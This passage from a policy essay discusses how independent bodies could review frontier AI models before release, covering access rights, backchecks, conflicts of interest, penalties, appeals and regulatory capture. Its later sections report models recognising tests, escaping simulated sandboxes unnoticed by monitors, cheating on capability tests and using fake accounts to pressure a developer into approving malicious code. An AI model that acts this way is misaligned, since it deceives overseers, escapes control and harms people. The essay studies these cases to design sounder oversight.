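Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator that hopes to see the next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and a legal right to access would remove that reason.

The right would have to cover more than the model's answers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether a model would subvert its controls:

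- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

A rival with two weeks of API access could test the second claim, but it would need training records and internal logs to check the first and third. Apollo would gain work if developers had to admit evaluators like it, but its argument seems sound. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*).

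Developers could still use up the review period by handing over documents late, so the period should start only when the evaluator has everything it needs. The evaluator also needs a deadline, or it could delay an entrant indefinitely. Its verdict should apply only to the version tested.

### Publication and backchecks

The body would publish its report on a date fixed in advance, much as Google's Project Zero does. The developer could request cuts but not make them, except for details that help people build weapons or break into computers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three tiers: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details about dangerous abilities. They warn that national-security designations expand if nobody defines them, and a developer would be tempted to call an embarrassing finding dangerous. A public register that listed every test before it began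 would at least show when a result was missing. The antidepressant trials give good reason to expect that vetoes distort the record, but nobody has measured how much they do so in AI.

Backchecks catch repeated lying better than a single lie. If a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the tests, a tester who falsifies one result has a 20% chance of being caught. A tester who falsifies five has a chance of

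1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Auditors in Gujarat routinely falsified pollution readings, so rechecking a random fifth of the readings was enough to expose the problem. A tester of an AI model might falsify only one result, such as the one on biological weapons, and a random sample could miss it. The second evaluator should therefore repeat every test of a catastrophic risk and sample only the rest. Even then, a tester could report the results accurately but slant its interpretation of them.

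### People with ties to developers

Testers should step aside if they own shares in the developer or a competitor, or used to work for one. Testers who leave should wait, perhaps a year, before joining a developer. A company could get around the waiting period by hinting at a job afterwards, and nobody seems to have tested whether waiting periods make testers stricter. In the supplier audits, teams that included a returning auditor recorded slightly fewer violations, which offers a little support for rotating staff.

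Strict rules against ties to AI developers would exclude many of the best people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A sensible compromise would let people with ties design and run tests, with a second person checking their work, but bar them from deciding whether a model may be released. That decision also requires technical judgement, but it takes fewer people than testing does, and the panel making it can question the testers.

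### Penalties and the government backstop

Reviewers should face one penalty for hiding flaws and another for inventing them. The penalty for hiding flaws works only if somebody can later prove that the reviewer knew about them, so reviewers would have to keep records of their tests.

The second could also silence honest people. Suppose a rival earns $30 million if the body confirms its report, and pays a fine F if the body rejects it. If p is the chance of confirmation, reporting is profitable when

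p × $30 million > (1 − p) × F

A malicious report with a 5% chance of fooling the body stops being profitable once the fine F exceeds about $1.6 million. The fine can be this small because the report delays nothing while the body checks it. But a university researcher who earns nothing from a confirmed report would still risk a fine on one that was 90% likely to be right. Fining only those who misrepresent what they did or saw would be fairer, although a careful rival could then exaggerate without breaking the rule.

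Somebody has to enforce all these conditions, and a government can if it has the power to demand documents, overrule a verdict or replace the reviewer. The histories of nuclear power, auditing and stockbroking support giving a government this role, though those industries also differed in other ways. Companies could weaken enforcement by waiting for a friendlier administration or lobbying to keep the supervising agency short of money. Officials could also use these powers against a company they disliked, so they should have to give written reasons that a court can review.

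### A right of appeal

An appeal protects a company from an unfair rejection. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For example, the developer could have three days to review a draft, and its objections would appear beside the final report. A separate panel would have to rule on any appeal within about ten days, because a three-month appeal is little use when rivals release models every few weeks. Big developers could still wear reviewers down by contesting every sentence.

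The case of the Oregon surgeon shows the danger of reviewers whom nobody can overrule, but it does not show that appeals prevent abuse. Appeals also create a bias if only the developer can appeal, because only harsh verdicts are reconsidered and reviewers who dislike being overruled will learn to pass more models.

### Giving outsiders the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a way to balance that pressure. They started from the problem that regulators and companies cooperate better when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but that this also makes capture and corruption easier. Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite had studied 96 Australian agencies and found that they were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, covered a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors, or employed many people from the industry they regulated. A body that reviewed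 frontier models would probably meet all four conditions.

Tripartism, a proposed solution to regulatory capture, adds a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. For AI, the group could appeal against a lenient verdict, just as the developer can appeal against a harsh one.

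They describe how captured a regulator is with a number α between 0 and 1:

regulator's payoff = (1 − α) × public's gain + α × company's gain

The parameter α measures how closely a regulator's goals match a company's, from 0 if the regulator ignores the company's interests to 1 if it wants exactly what the company wants. The company can raise α by lobbying or bribery, but if public-interest groups can also enforce the rules, it has to win over every one of them too. Suppose leniency is worth $30 million to a developer, and winning over the regulator or any one group costs $8 million. The developer would pay $24 million to capture the regulator and two groups, but it would not pay $32 million to capture the regulator and three.

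Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a little capture can be good. A regulator that doesn't care about a company's costs may keep making demands after the company has done everything useful. Similarly, a reviewer of AI models that doesn't care about delay could keep asking for more tests.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for giving interest groups more power "purely theoretical", and they worry about overzealous groups that would rather fight than cooperate. John Scholz found that workplace-safety enforcement in 34 US states was less effective where workers complained more to the regulator, although poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups more power is unlikely to serve the public.

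Secrecy is a further problem for AI. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of a public-interest group to see the regulator's information, so that members can replace leaders captured by the industry. Nobody would share details of an unreleased model's dangerous abilities that widely. A few cleared representatives could see the details, but the group's other members could not easily check on those representatives, and a developer might find them easier to win over.

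The third party can be a business rather than a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car-rental companies could help police the quality of cars. Hospitals and banks that buy AI might play a similar role, since they lose money both when a model is unsafe and when a good one arrives late.

### How to diagnose capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. Industry often benefits from regulation, and a company often has a motive to influence it, but neither fact proves capture. They ask for three kinds of evidence:

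- an account of what the public interest required, specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The experiment that swaps the names on test results would provide the second kind of evidence but not the third, proof of intent. By this standard, a company whose tests unintentionally favour its own models would not count as capturing anyone, though its rival would suffer just as much. It seems reasonable to require proof of intent before punishing a company, but a body can fix a biased test without it.

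A reviewing body could make capture easier to diagnose later by publishing its standards before it sees a model, recording the reasons for every verdict, and logging its contacts with developers. These records would help with the three kinds of evidence, respectively.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose an AI review prevents $500 million of harm a year, but biased delays cost the public $200 million. Capture is weak, because the public is still $300 million better off than with no review, and the sensible response is to reduce the bias. If the delays cost $600 million, capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no review or a completely new one. Nobody can estimate such figures well for AI, so critics and defenders of a review could easily disagree about whether capture is weak or strong.

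### A hypothetical release

Suppose five companies, A to E, build frontier models, and A is about to release a new one. A law lets an independent body hold the model back, subject to appeal. The review takes 30 days:

- Before it starts, B, C, D and E each submit up to ten tests. They also submit flaws they suspect from A's earlier public models, with steps to reproduce them.
- On day 1, A gives the body a fixed version of the model, including its reasoning. The rivals never get access, so they have no answers to copy.
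- By day 15, the body has run every test on A's model and on the rivals' latest public models.
- By day 20, a second evaluator has repeated all the tests of catastrophic risks and a random fifth of the others.
- A then corrects factual errors and may appeal. On day 30 the body publishes its decision and the results, without dangerous details.

Rivals without access to the new model can't explore it, which is a real drawback because good testers adapt their questions to the answers. But a rival's most valuable contribution may be new ideas about what to test, which it can still supply.

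In the first case, B's finding is true. B submits a way to make A's models help with a cyberattack, it works in 4 of the body's 200 attempts (2%), and the body holds the model back until A fixes the problem. If the second evaluator makes only 100 attempts, it has about a 13% chance of seeing no successes even if the true rate is 2%. A could present the lack of successes as proof that B was wrong, so the second evaluator should make at least as many attempts as the first. A could also train its model to refuse B's exact wording and leave the weakness in place, so the body would have to test the fix with new wording. The body could still wrongly decide that 2% is an acceptable rate.

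C's finding is malicious. It submits chemistry questions that A's model answers, and calls the answers a serious weapons risk. The body runs the same questions on C's own model, gets similar answers and rates the risk as minor. A launches on time. C would have a better chance of delaying A if it chose a small fault that it had just fixed in its own model, because A's model would then look worse in the comparison. The body would have to judge the severity itself, and might overrate it out of caution. C could also take its allegation straight to the press or to officials, as Amazon did with Anthropic's model in June. The review's rules could not stop the government from acting before the body had finished.

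D knows that A's models can evade monitoring, but it owns shares in A and submits nothing. Another company may report the same flaw. If each rival has an independent 50% chance of noticing it, the review misses it about 6% of the time when all four are honest and half the time when only one is. The true chance of missing it would probably be higher, because companies with similar methods miss similar things. The body might learn of D's silence only after an accident, and D could escape a penalty by keeping no records.

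A might also hide what it knows about its own model. August (2026), who audits AI systems, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's teams saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of July's break-out. She wants the law to set a deadline for reporting incidents, and she wants independent audits that include developers' testing environments. But she also describes a university whose chatbot opened students' private records. The engineers fixed the problem and made no official record of it, because no rule required one. A law that requires developers to report incidents would therefore also have to require them to keep records.

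### Too few companies

With five developers, drawing a rival by lot to test each model would do little to stop them trading favours. Each rival would still test about one in four of developer A's models, which is often enough to return a favour. Keeping the tester anonymous would not help much either, because A would have only four companies to suspect and might recognise one by its style of testing. The design above instead invites all the rivals to submit tests, but they could still agree to go easy on one another.

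Drawing the independent evaluators by lot would work better, but there are few of them too. If only three could test for biological weapons and one were excluded for a conflict of interest, A would have an even chance of guessing which of the other two was drawn first, and only one would be left for the second draw.

### Models that recognise tests

Backchecks rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so two honest evaluators can get the same falsely reassuring result.

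AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Such reasoning does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it makes a test that found no problems harder to trust.

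Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because models can now do more without writing anything down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that would take six minutes. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some of the properties that help monitoring weakened faster than expected.

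AISI also tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes while an automatic monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But a second evaluator using the same monitor would probably miss many of the same escapes.

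Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI has found models cheating in capability tests, and regards its count of detected attempts as a minimum. If a model gets a high hacking score by finding the answers, a reviewer might hold it back for an ability it lacks.

Biased reviewers have more freedom when a test result has more than one plausible explanation. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The model's developer would prefer the first explanation, and a rival would prefer the second. A backcheck that only repeated the test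 could not determine which is correct.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A developer should therefore not be able to overturn a bad result on appeal just by showing that its model recognised the test.

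A favorable test result needs support from other evidence. Reviewers can check training records to see whether the developer accidentally rewarded deception, and logs of the company's internal use to see what the model did on real work. The model may suspect a test during that work too, but the developer did not stage the work for the evaluator. The developer controls both sources, so a review depends more on guaranteed access as tests become harder to trust.
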